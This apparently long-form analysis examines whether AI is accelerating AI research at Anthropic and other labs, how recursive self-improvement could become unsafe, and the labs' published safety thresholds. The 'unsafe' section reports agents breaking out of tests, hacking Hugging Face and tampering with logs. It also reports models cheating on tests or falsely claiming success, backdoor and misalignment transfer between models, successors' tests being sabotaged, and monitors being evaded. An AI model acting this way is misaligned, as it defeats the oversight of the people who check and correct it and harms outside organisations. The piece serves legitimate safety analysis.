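Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, accepts that the redactions make the assessment harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the material was redacted because it is commercially sensitive and because it could give other companies a "roadmap" for going faster. The second reason is plausible, since a description of the changes that doubled a laboratory's pace would be very useful to its rivals. It is a weaker reason to withhold growth rates, because they don't reveal how the improvement was made.

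McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish, in the following weeks, its own analysis of its pace. If that analysis includes the history of algorithmic efficiency, even as an index that starts at 100, outsiders could test part of METR's argument. Another outside group with the same access would also help, because it might interpret the ambiguous evidence differently.

Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic also dropped one planned part of the assessment midway through, METR's check of how the company divides its compute between making models more capable and making them safe. METR had not yet reached a conclusion.

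### Twelve times the productivity, twice the pace

Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures than METR. In informal Slack polls in October, some estimated that the newest internal model made them 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. EconoTimes and Infobae report 12 as the top of the range. The Indian Express reports it as roughly the average, and as double the figure staff gave a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR put little weight on the polls because people had answered with little thought, and because individual productivity gains don't produce an equal gain for a company.

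Amdahl's formula for bottlenecks shows how both figures could be right. If AI makes 52% of the work 12 times as fast and the rest stays the same, the work as a whole goes 1.9 times as fast. If AI accounts for only a factor of 1.6 in that speedup, as METR's 80% guess implies, it needs to speed up only about 41% of the work. These percentages are only an illustration. Nobody has measured the share of Anthropic's research that AI speeds up, and a twelvefold gain on every task in that share is unlikely.

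People may also produce more without achieving much more. A researcher who can make a chart in one minute instead of 12 may make a dozen, including several she would not have made by hand. She is right that the charts would have taken 12 times as long without AI, but most of the value was probably in the first two or three.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets such claims more strictly. Redwood, a non-profit that studies AI safety, was responding to an earlier claim of a fourfold gain. It imagines that Anthropic could trade all its AI assistance for technical staff who did four hours of work in every hour, including thinking and meetings, without burning out. If the gain were truly fourfold, Anthropic would value the two equally. Redwood thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were that useful. Under this definition, a twelvefold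 gain would be worth as much as having staff who did three months of work every week, and only doubling the pace would then be disappointing.

People are also bad at judging their own speed. In an earlier METR experiment, described in IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか?*, 16 experienced programmers worked on software they knew well. METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. The programmers expected AI to make them 24% faster and afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster, but they took 19% longer when allowed to use it.

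The slowdown matters little now because most of the programmers used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic has long since replaced. The error in their estimates is still informative. If they meant that tasks had taken 20% less time, they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. An error that large would turn a true gain of eight into a reported gain of 12, so the other explanations are still needed to account for the gap to 1.9.

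METR had also questioned an earlier Anthropic survey with the opposite result. Anthropic used that survey in its February 2026 risk report to support its argument that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. In a review published in May, METR (2026) agreed with that conclusion but found that the survey provided little evidence for it, because the sample was small, the possible answers were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

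A better measurement would repeat the randomised experiment inside a laboratory. Managers could list real research projects, randomly assign each team either the newest model or last year's, and compare how long the projects took and how good the results were. The experiment would put half the teams at a disadvantage to their rivals by giving them an inferior tool, and it would still miss effects on the company as a whole.

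### The laboratories' own figures

Most other numbers come from the companies themselves. Anthropic publishes the most, and its figures measure such different things that putting them side by side is useful:

| Measure at Anthropic | Figure | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code that Claude wrote, May 2026 | Over 80% | Easy code counts as much as hard code |
| Code merged per engineer, compared with 2021–2025 | 8 times | Measures quantity, not value |
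| Success on the hardest, least specified coding tasks, May 2026 | 76% | Covers coding, not research |
| Speed-up of a piece of training code, April 2026 | 52 times | One task with a fixed score |
| AI research that Claude "leads", August 2026 | 26% | Anthropic's own models did the rating |

Anthropic acknowledges in *When AI builds itself* that the eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. It defends the figure by saying that it doesn't reward people for writing more lines, so they have no reason to pad their work. But a model can write longer code than a person would have, even if nobody intends to inflate the count.

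Anthropic gives each new model the same training code and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. This is impressive evidence of progress at optimising code, but it doesn't mean that Anthropic's real training runs became 52 times as fast, because its engineers have presumably already removed most of the easy waste from the code for those runs.

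The last row comes from an index of research automation in Anthropic's September post on measuring the pace of AI development. By that index, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research in August under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. This is more informative than a count of code because it concerns who directs the work. But whether Claude "leads" a project is a matter of interpretation, and a model that rates its own company's projects may overstate Claude's role. A person could measure that bias by rating a sample of the projects without seeing the model's ratings.

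Even a perfect measure of AI's share would not show how much it speeds up research. If Claude led a quarter of the projects and finished each in the time people would have needed, the share would be 25%, but the pace would change only through whatever the freed researchers did instead. An AI might also double the pace without leading any projects, by removing the most tedious step from each one. The share helps show who is in control, while the pace affects how much time others have to prepare.

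OpenAI's "research intern" handles tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026) reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed a person to step in. Neither OpenAI nor Google has published an outside assessment like METR's of its overall pace, and Google's own safety report on Argon found no significant acceleration.

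Anthropic's public view also changed quickly. Benzinga (2026) reported that in August the company said AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, and that it was less confident of this than before because its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR, which also saw a private version of that month's risk report, as saying that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration". A figure just under two would be close to METR's, but Anthropic was estimating AI's effect on its research, while METR's doubling compares the company with its own past and includes all causes, not just AI.

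### The sceptics' case

One objection comes from the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in a comment on the LessWrong page *nostalgebraist's Shortform* written after METR's assessment. Nostalgebraist points out that something similar had happened in mid-to-late 2024, when the best score on the public Epoch index began to rise about twice as fast. That acceleration was mainly at OpenAI, which had just introduced reasoning models trained with large-scale reinforcement learning. Anthropic showed no such change at the time.

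Anthropic's rate of progress also roughly doubled, about a year after OpenAI's, and the change is visible even without counting internal models. Each company sped up once, so the frontier has not accelerated to four times its original pace. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because agents were not good enough in 2024. Anthropic may simply have started large-scale reinforcement learning later, and people may be mistaking a later instance of the same acceleration for the effect of AI on research.

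This fits several of METR's own findings, including the lower estimate of 1.4 when all developers' models are included and the large role of other causes in late 2025. It also fits METR's warning that Anthropic's growth before then may have been unusually slow. If a company improves slowly for two years and then catches up with the rest of the industry, its acceleration is weak evidence of what AI can do for research.

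METR found that Anthropic's training compute did not grow faster, which is some evidence that the company didn't speed up just by using much more compute for reinforcement learning. But Anthropic could have moved compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning, or used the same amount better. METR saw the history of both kinds of training, but the redactions keep readers from checking whether either happened.

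OpenAI is a better test of whether agents speed up AI research, because its researchers also use capable agents and reasoning models have already accelerated its progress once. If agents now speed up research a great deal, OpenAI's line should bend upwards a second time. nostalgebraist describes its slope as roughly constant since 2024, which favours the sceptical explanation so far. However, public scores lag behind unreleased models, and the change at Anthropic was also less clear before METR included the company's newest models. An assessment of OpenAI with similar access could settle much of this.

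Another doubt is that Anthropic was buying more compute every year, which would normally speed up its progress. METR's answer covers only training compute, whose growth did not accelerate. Researchers also need chips for small experiments, and a large increase there could speed up algorithmic progress even if nobody used AI. METR considered experiment compute as a possible bottleneck, but its public findings do not include how fast that compute grew. They also do not include how much of the progress came from hiring, although METR had the staff numbers.

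The choice of benchmarks could bias the estimate in either direction. The index measures verifiable tasks, where reinforcement learning works best, so it may overstate improvement on vaguer work such as choosing a research direction. Developers can also train too closely to the tests. But METR says growth in the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world impact.

Saturation also makes capability estimates less reliable. In the formula above, a rise from 95% to 97% on a benchmark counts for more than six times as much capability as a rise from 50% to 52%, so a few errors in the answer key can greatly change a high-scoring model's estimated capability. The title of METR's later study of public models, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), begins *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and adds that they "are getting harder to measure". Harder tests would help,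 but researchers would also have to run the old models on them to compare the new pace of improvement with the old one.

At the time, Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public later in November, perhaps in the largest such sale ever, and a claim of doubling speed appeals to investors. Tom's Hardware made the same point about the company's June figures, which no outsider had audited and which appeared days after it had filed to go public.

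METR's figure is less open to this suspicion. METR is funded by donations and took no payment from Anthropic, though it accepted free use of the company's models, mostly for analysing the data. One member of the team had talked to Anthropic about a job and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions. These pressures don't obviously favour a high estimate. Faster progress may please investors, but it also gives regulators a reason to intervene, and Anthropic's chief executive had called for a slower pace while the assessment was under way. The redactions are a greater worry, because Anthropic decided which evidence readers could see.

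### Forecasts after the assessment

METR's result surprised many people who follow the subject closely. According to Mowshowitz, METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Greenblatt may still be right. If the true acceleration is 1.3, the low end of what METR considers unsurprising, and AI caused 80% of it, then AI makes progress about 1.2 times as fast, which is within his range.

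Mowshowitz made only a minor adjustment because he already expected rapid progress. He thinks the measured pace is several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. He says a naive extrapolation would put full RSI less than a year away. It is naive because METR found that AI mostly assists people, and a trend in how much it helps them doesn't show when it could replace them.

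Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated from Anthropic's automation figures. He expects Claude to lead the company's internal research by mid-2027 and thinks nearly full automation by the end of that year is plausible. The projected dates depend heavily on the choice of curve. A straight line through 1% in February 2026 and 26% in August reaches 50% around February 2027 and 100% a year later. An S-shaped logistic curve through the same points reaches 50% in October 2026 and 90% early in 2027.

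Neither curve accounts for how the remaining work may differ from the work AI already does. The first quarter of a laboratory's research that AI takes over probably consists of the projects with the clearest goals and the quickest tests. If much of the rest resembles the open-ended questions in the shadow evaluations, the curve should flatten, unless new models improve on such questions as quickly as they did at coding.

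METR's future measurements could help distinguish these forecasts. If the change in late 2025 was a one-off, the index should keep rising at about the same rate, and the gap between Anthropic and its rivals should stop widening once those rivals make the same change. If AI is compounding its own progress, the rate should rise again with the next few models even if compute and staff grow no faster than before.

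## How a self-improving system could become unsafe

METR estimates that Anthropic may be improving its models about twice as fast as it used to. This faster pace would become dangerous if people could no longer tell what the systems were doing or correct them in time. Chan, Winter and colleagues warned of this in September 2026 in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They define an intelligence explosion as AI speeding up AI research so much that years of progress take months or less. The group of 22 includes the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Recursive co-founder Jeff Clune.

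Recursive self-improvement raises three concerns: society could have too little time to adapt, people could lose control of the systems, and whoever had the best systems could escape the usual checks on power. Of the three, loss of control depends most on how the research loop works. It could happen in at least four ways: the loop may optimise for scores from a faulty evaluator, a system may pass unwanted goals to its successors, changes may arrive faster than people can review them, and dangerous capabilities may appear inside a company before outsiders can test for them.

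### The loop optimises a faulty evaluator

A loop that keeps whatever raises a score will also keep changes that exploit flaws in the score, and an evaluator that is good enough for one generation of the system may be too weak for the next. Suppose a system proposes 1,000 changes, of which 20 are real improvements and 50 are exploits. If the evaluator accepts all the real improvements and catches 90% of the exploits, five of the 25 accepted changes are exploits. If the next version is better at finding flaws and proposes 200 exploits along with 20 real improvements, the same evaluator accepts 20 exploits, which are half of the accepted changes.

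The same can happen when the score is meant to measure safety. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, cites company tests that used impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat in 45% of cases, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29%. These rates overstate the problem in ordinary work, because cheating is the only way to pass an impossible task.

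In July 2026, agents did much more than cheat on a test. OpenAI had given about 1,200 agents a set of computer-security tests to complete in isolation from one another. Chan and colleagues describe how the agents coordinated, gained internet access without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. METR, which investigated, thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scorer worked. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests.

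These incidents are relevant to RSI because the agents at OpenAI apparently left their task to seek information about their evaluator. An automated AI researcher would often have legitimate access to the code that evaluates it, so it would not need to break in anywhere. The incidents are not themselves examples of RSI because, as far as anyone has reported, the agents were not improving themselves or building successors.

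Developers can respond by using hidden tests and fixing loopholes as the search finds them. Selection on private scores may be why AIDE²'s rate of reward hacking fell from 55% to 32%. But those tasks had a true answer to check against, such as how fast a program runs in real training. Bowkis and colleagues point out that nobody can safely give a very capable system the chance to do serious harm to see whether it would, so developers have to rely on indirect tests, which a system can learn to pass.

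Open-ended search makes a self-improving system harder to keep safe, because a system that also rewrites its own criteria has no fixed score for people to strengthen. In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, Clune acknowledges that open-ended algorithms carry unique risks because they are creative and can surprise the people who run them.

### Unwanted goals pass to the next generation

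Current models help write the training data, grade the answers and design the tests for their successors. A fault in one model could therefore pass to the next, even if nobody intended it.

Suppose each generation keeps a desired property, such as admitting its mistakes, with probability 0.98, independently of what happened before. The probability that the property survives 20 generations is 0.98^20, or about 0.67. For the property to have a 95% chance of surviving that long, each generation would have to keep it with probability 0.9974, a failure rate of about 1 in 390.

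Independence is a strong assumption, and the answer changes a lot without it:

| Assumption | Chance that the 20th generation has the property |
|---|---|
| A 2% risk of loss in each generation, independently | 67% |
| The risk starts at 2% and grows by a tenth each generation | 30% |
| Five separate properties must all survive, each with a 2% risk | 13% |
| The training method either always works (98%) or never does (2%) | 98% |
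| A 2% risk, but people restore a lost property half the time in the next generation | 96% |

The original calculation may overstate the risk because a laboratory tends to reuse its training methods. If a method really works, it will probably work again, so the generations of models succeed or fail together. People can also notice a fault and repair it, or go back to an older model.

This may be too optimistic, because more capable successors are harder to test and safety requires more than one property. A system that has lost the property may also hide the loss. If people restored the property only 5% of the time instead of half the time, the figure in the last row would fall from 96% to 78%.

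Experiments suggest that models can inherit faults through data that looks harmless and would pass a filter for suspicious content. In "subliminal learning", a student model picks up a trait from a teacher model by training on output that has no obvious connection to the trait. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) reports that students trained on a teacher's paraphrases became about 19 percentage points more likely to prefer dolphins when the text was unrelated to that preference, and about 18 points more likely when the text contradicted it.

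Harmful traits can spread in the same way as a harmless fondness for dolphins. *Beyond Owls* (2026) describes how a tendency to hack can be transferred, as can a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment*, Askin (2026) found that a student could also inherit a teacher's misalignment, its tendency to act against its developers' intentions. This happened even when the student wrote the training text itself and the teacher only guided it.

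These results show that inheritance is possible but don't show that it is common. *Beyond Owls* warns that the effect is sensitive to the exact setup. According to the paraphrase study, transfer is well established only when teacher and student are built on the same underlying model, and results for different models are mixed. This may protect a successor that developers train from scratch with a new design. It offers less protection if they keep retraining the same model, which is the faster way to run an improvement loop. Developers can record which model produced each piece of data and test that model directly, instead of only filtering the data.

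A system might also pass on its goals deliberately. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, an Apollo Research report (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), calls this a "misalignment cycle". A misaligned agent corrupts its successor's training data or sabotages the tests that would expose the problem, and the more capable successor then does the same. The report presents this as a threat to prepare for. The agent would need to have a lasting goal, hide it and know how to build it into another model. Each of these is uncertain today, though an agent that is better at AI research would presumably also be better at building its goal into another model.

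Bowkis and colleagues argue that the process can fail without any sabotage. In the plan they examine, each model helps produce the evidence that its successor is safe, and people do less of the work each time. If the agents make honest mistakes that reviewers can't spot, everyone may approve a dangerous successor. For example, they imagine an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested, a mistake that a human researcher would be unlikely to make.

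They also worry that a laboratory could treat several tests as independent evidence when the tests miss the same faults. Suppose a quarter of newly trained successors have lost the desired property. The laboratory runs three tests, each of which misses 20% of faulty systems, and scraps any successor that fails one. If the tests make their mistakes independently, only 0.27% of the approved successors are faulty, and the property has a 95% chance of lasting 20 generations. If all three miss the same faulty systems, 6.25% of the approved successors are faulty, and the chance falls to 28%. In both cases, the laboratory would see three passes for each approved successor. If copies of one model design, run and interpret the tests, the tests are more likely to miss the same faulty systems.

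### Changes arrive faster than people can review them

Waiting for people slows the self-improvement loop. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic reports that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. If the rest of the work stayed the same, removing the wait would make those sessions about five times as fast. This gives a company a strong reason to review less, especially if it thinks its rivals are doing the same.

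Anthropic already relies on AI monitors for most review. The monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week, and people read about 50 of those. Since the monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, people read at most about one in a million of all transcripts. Pistillo and colleagues infer from OpenAI's reports that between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 of its internal coding sessions went to a person for review.

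These fractions are a poor measure of safety because most of the sessions are routine, and having people read a million of them would make nobody safer. Other AI systems also filter the flags before people see them. If 1% of the flags were serious and people picked 50 a week at random, they would see one serious case every two weeks on average, so much depends on how good the filter is.

A more useful measure is the share of real problems that both the monitors and the people miss. If the monitors miss 10% of problems and people look only at what the monitors flag, the system misses at least 10%. If people also overlook 20% of the problems that reach them, the total rises to 28%. Pistillo and colleagues propose measuring this by secretly planting flaws in agents' work, as American airport security does when it projects images of fake weapons onto its X-ray screens. Apollo has tested monitors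 at Anthropic and OpenAI in this way, but nobody has published a similar test of the people who review what monitors flag.

A system can still do damage after a monitor quickly flags it. In September 2026, an agent in an OpenAI training run got around network restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. The company's monitor flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI did not stop the run for another 2.5 hours. A large incident could also overwhelm the reviewers. At 50 transcripts a week, they would need nearly two years to read 5,000 flagged transcripts, although a company would surely assign more people in an emergency.

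Reviewers may also approve things they haven't really judged. In 86% of cases in an Anthropic experiment, people making research decisions chose the option that their AI agent had secretly been told to favour. How worrying this is depends on how often they would have chosen it anyway.

Monitoring becomes harder still if the models become less transparent. A monitor can search a model's written reasoning for signs of cheating or deception. Chan and colleagues say recent generations of systems have become harder to oversee, citing OpenAI's safety document for GPT-6 Astra. The admission is more credible because it is awkward for OpenAI to make about its flagship model. An improvement loop could unintentionally make the problem worse. If it rewards speed, it may favour short, compressed reasoning that is faster to produce but that a person can't follow.

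None of this proves that oversight is already inadequate. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out that capabilities can grow faster than the means of controlling them while safeguards are still more than sufficient. A constant gap between the two may also have been unsafe from the start. A company would have to measure what its reviewers miss to know whether its oversight is adequate.

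### Capabilities appear inside the company first

A company can use a new model in its own research long before releasing it. Pistillo and colleagues note that reports on new models come out with the public release and don't include how much of the company's research the models already do. In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time. OpenAI used around 10,000 coordinated agents for 88 hours on its Navier–Stokes result, and they produced 130 billion tokens. A person reading full time would need roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years to read it all.

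Internal use has some safety advantages. The company can record everything the agents do, limit what they can reach and switch them off, and criminals can't simply buy access. But agents inside the company may be able to work on its training code and safety tests, which an ordinary customer can't touch. The July incidents started in internal tests and still affected other organisations.

The delay before outsiders can test a model matters more when progress speeds up. If the pace doubles, a company that uses a model for four months before outsiders can examine it gets as far ahead as it once did in eight. In an intelligence explosion, the lead could be much bigger. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for the returns to research effort, where a value above one means that progress accelerates once AI does all the research. With values in that range and no other bottlenecks,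 the pace would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. Progress that takes a year at today's pace would then take about five weeks, and a four-month delay would hide more than three years of such progress from outsiders.

That forecast depends on favourable assumptions. Cunningham and colleagues used a return of 1, at which the pace would stay constant. Chan and colleagues also note that training runs can take three months or more. If every improvement needed such a run, only six would fit into a year and a half, and each would have to raise the pace by about 47% to reach a tenfold gain. Quicker methods, such as further training of an existing model, might get around this limit. Ord shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that growth can't head towards a singularity unless the time for each trip around the loop rapidly approaches zero.

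John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, takes a calmer view. He told the Associated Press, in the article Fortune republished, that models have helped build their successors for years and that earlier attempts to have AI improve AI brought minor gains rather than big creative leaps. Chan and colleagues agree that AI's contribution has not yet reached the level that would set off an explosion, though they think newer systems are probably close. Outside testers would need to be working inside the companies before AI reached that level, because they would have little time to negotiate access afterwards.

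### Automated alignment research

The same kind of loop can work on safety. Alignment research tries to make AI systems reliably do what their developers intend. If agents could speed it up as much as other AI research, safety might keep pace. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested this at Anthropic with ten known failures, including deception, reward hacking and sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong).

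For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct it in a small open model. They read the literature, proposed training methods and shared their results, and each method got about 30 minutes of training on one GPU. The agents' score was the geometric mean of results on three to five benchmarks, so a poor result on any one of them pulled the score down sharply. For example, a method that closes 90% of the gap to a perfect score on one benchmark and none on another scores zero, while a method that closes 30% and 40% scores about 35%. The researchers rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

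The best methods reduced all ten failures on a held-out benchmark. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and mostly worked in Petri, an automated audit that puts a model through conversations designed to bring out bad behaviour. When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the gains did not generalise. This is useful evidence about faulty evaluators, since several different tests seem much harder to pass with a trick than one.

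The researchers also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, covering seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. Chen, Wen and Kirchner don't treat this as a direct contest, because each person had at most eight hours to develop an idea and couldn't improve it after seeing results, while the agents' best method came from roughly 150 attempts. Cost may be the more important difference, because an agent cost about $4 an hour and the human researchers received $150.

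Another experiment comes closer to recursive self-improvement. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65% on the Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The best dataset contained only about 2,400 examples. This is encouraging for the problem of inheritance, because a weaker model made a stronger one safer by this measure. However, Sonnet 5 was optimising for the Petri score here, whereas the main experiments used Petri as an independent test. The researchers also didn't check whether the gains would survive a long period of further reinforcement learning.

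A monitor detected cheating by agents in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same model, hoping for a luckier score, but some agents copied the format of a benchmark or tried to disguise a forbidden plan. None of the winning methods came from detected cheating. The true rate of cheating could be higher, because the monitor ran on Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents, and may have shared their blind spots.

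The experiment can verify that a known failure became less common on particular tests, but people still have to decide which failures matter and whether the tests resemble real use. Chen, Wen and Kirchner say that agents have nothing to optimise when a failure is too new or too rare to have a benchmark. Some failures may appear only when an agent works for several days, so each experiment would take far longer than a half-hour training run. Alignment could then improve more slowly than capabilities, even if agents did both kinds of research equally well.

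People also have to understand the fixes they approve. Each agent wrote a short paper about its method before seeing the result and couldn't change the paper afterwards, which makes it harder to invent an explanation later. But a person who spent half an hour on each of the 1,601 papers would need about 20 working weeks to read them all.

### Automated red teaming

Red teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses, can help with failures that have no benchmark yet. Clune argues that open-ended search suits this work and cites Rainbow Teaming, a 2024 method that people now at Recursive worked on. The method generates many different kinds of prompts that make a model misbehave, instead of perfecting a single attack. Developers can then use these prompts to correct the model.

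A failure found by red-teaming is easy to verify, because anyone can run the prompt again and read the answer. A search that finds no failures is only weak evidence that the model is safe. If 10,000 typical requests produce no failures, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000, but a model that handles a million requests a day could still fail up to 300 times a day. Red-teaming prompts are deliberately unusual, so their results can't be used to make even that estimate for ordinary use.

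People also need to check what the search counts as a failure. If another model judges the answers and misjudges some, the search will collect those errors along with real weaknesses. After developers train a model on the prompts that made it fail, they need to search again, because the model may have learned to handle those prompts while keeping the underlying fault.

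## Whether firms should pursue it, and under what rules

Clune gives automated red teaming as one of three reasons for building self-improving AI despite its dangers. He also believes that the benefits outweigh the risks, and that humanity will build such AI whatever he does. He says he has thought about the question for over a decade. In 2024 he co-wrote an article in *Science* that urged humanity to prioritise AI safety.

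### The case for building it

Clune hopes that superintelligence will cure all diseases, create abundance, make education almost free and meet people's needs without further damage to the planet. Very capable AI might well do much of this. But it could do so even if firms built it more slowly or with less automation, so the question is what people would lose by getting it later.

About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence could prevent a third of those deaths, a one-year delay would lead to 20 million more deaths. With more than eight billion people alive, the delay would still save lives on average if it lowered the risk of human extinction by more than about a quarter of a percentage point. Counting future generations would strengthen the case for delay. But if the extra year didn't make AI safer, the delay would only add deaths. Clune's first reason therefore depends on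 whether a delay would reduce the risk, which he doesn't discuss.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, feels the harm of delay personally, since his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Yet in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he concluded that companies must slow down so that safety work can keep up.

Clune's second reason, inevitability, is more doubtful. Anthropic, which probably knows as much as anyone about how close the technology is, wrote in June that recursive self-improvement "is not inevitable". A commentary from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign-policy institute, replied that Anthropic had understated the "extraordinary barriers" to controlling it. Those barriers make RSI hard to prevent, but governments and companies could still influence when it happens and who does it first. Each new company in the field also makes Clune's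 prediction more likely to come true.

Even if someone is bound to build self-improving AI, adding another careful company doesn't necessarily reduce the risk. Suppose five companies each have an independent 4% chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is 18.5%. Adding a sixth company with a 2% chance raises the total to 20.1%. If the sixth company replaced one of the five, the total would fall to 16.8%. If it joined them and its example led the others to cut their own risk to 3%, the total would be 15.8%. Clune's argument works only if Recursive displaces a less careful company or leads the others to be more careful.

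Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, relies on a "race to the top", his term for changing how others behave. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He also admits that a leading company has the most influence, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is drawing its rivals into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to the top.

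The experiments on automated alignment research give some support to Clune's remaining reason, that self-improvement methods can make AI safer. But people designed and ran both those experiments and Clune's own examples. This evidence is a good reason to use AI heavily in safety research, but a much weaker reason to remove people from the research process.

### Assistance and full autonomy

Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional in a personal capacity, would regulate these two uses of AI very differently. He thinks it would be a bad idea to let AI control the development of its successors with little practical human oversight, and he supports laws against it worldwide. He also wants the largest AI companies to accept outside evaluators, disclose worrying incidents, maintain strong cybersecurity and undergo audits.

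Ball opposes any ban on using AI in AI research, a practice that has been normal for years. He fears that people afraid of an uncontrolled loop of self-improvement will write rules that also restrict ordinary AI assistance, and that medicine and economic growth will suffer. He also points out that every frontier company relies on AI to monitor agents, improve security and do alignment research, so a broad ban could make AI less safe.

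Others want to ban "superintelligent" AI, however it is built. US Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Keeping people in charge of research would not address their concern, because a team of people with good AI assistants might also build something that nobody could control.

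Ball and Anthropic at least agree about full autonomy. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that Anthropic said in its November filing that it did not expect to be able to safely use Claude to design and create new frontier models without meaningful human oversight. This is a problem for Recursive, because Socher's definition of RSI requires a fully automatic pipeline.

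An automatic pipeline could still have checkpoints where people decide whether it may continue. So whether someone like Ball would accept Recursive's goal depends on details such as how often the pipeline stops, what reviewers can see and whether they ever refuse to let it continue. A law that only required a person to sign off would be easy to satisfy, because reviewers can approve changes they don't understand. Rejection rates and the share of deliberately planted flaws that reviewers catch would be better evidence than sign-offs that people control the pipeline.

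### What the large laboratories promise

The three largest laboratories have published thresholds for AI that improves AI and the steps they would take if they reached them. The table summarises OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as of April 2025, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework as of September 2025 and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as of July 2026.

| Threshold | What the company looks for | What should follow |
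|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | AI helps as much as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Stronger security |
| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman AI research scientist, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time needed in 2024, sustained for months | A halt to further development until OpenAI has defined adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | Stronger security and a review of the safety case before large-scale internal use |
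| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can replace any team of Google's AI researchers at similar cost | The same, with still stronger security |
| Anthropic, automated research | AI doubles the pace of progress, or a model could replace all the company's researchers and engineers at competitive cost | More monitoring, security work, alignment tests and public reporting |

These thresholds are far apart. A good assistant for every researcher is a much lower bar than Anthropic's threshold of a doubled pace, since an individual's productivity can rise several times over while the company speeds up only a little. Critical, OpenAI's highest level, is far above that, because a step that took five months in 2024 would have to take one month.

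Google's term "substantially" leaves the company a lot of room for interpretation, as the contrast between its safety report on Argon and Pichai's remarks to investors suggests.

OpenAI's promise to halt at Critical is the strictest, and the company has already had to apply the same level to cybersecurity. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described early evidence that Astra might reach that level. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and held its largest planned run until 28 August. On 1 September, it confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra* and said the model needed stronger safeguards. It began releasing the model two days later.

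The rule therefore affected what OpenAI did, but OpenAI also decided when its safeguards were good enough. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework at the same time, and that the new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs. A company that accepts such a cost is taking the problem seriously. But a halt that lasts until the company defines adequate safeguards could last a few weeks or several years, and outsiders can't predict which.

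### Anthropic crosses its own line

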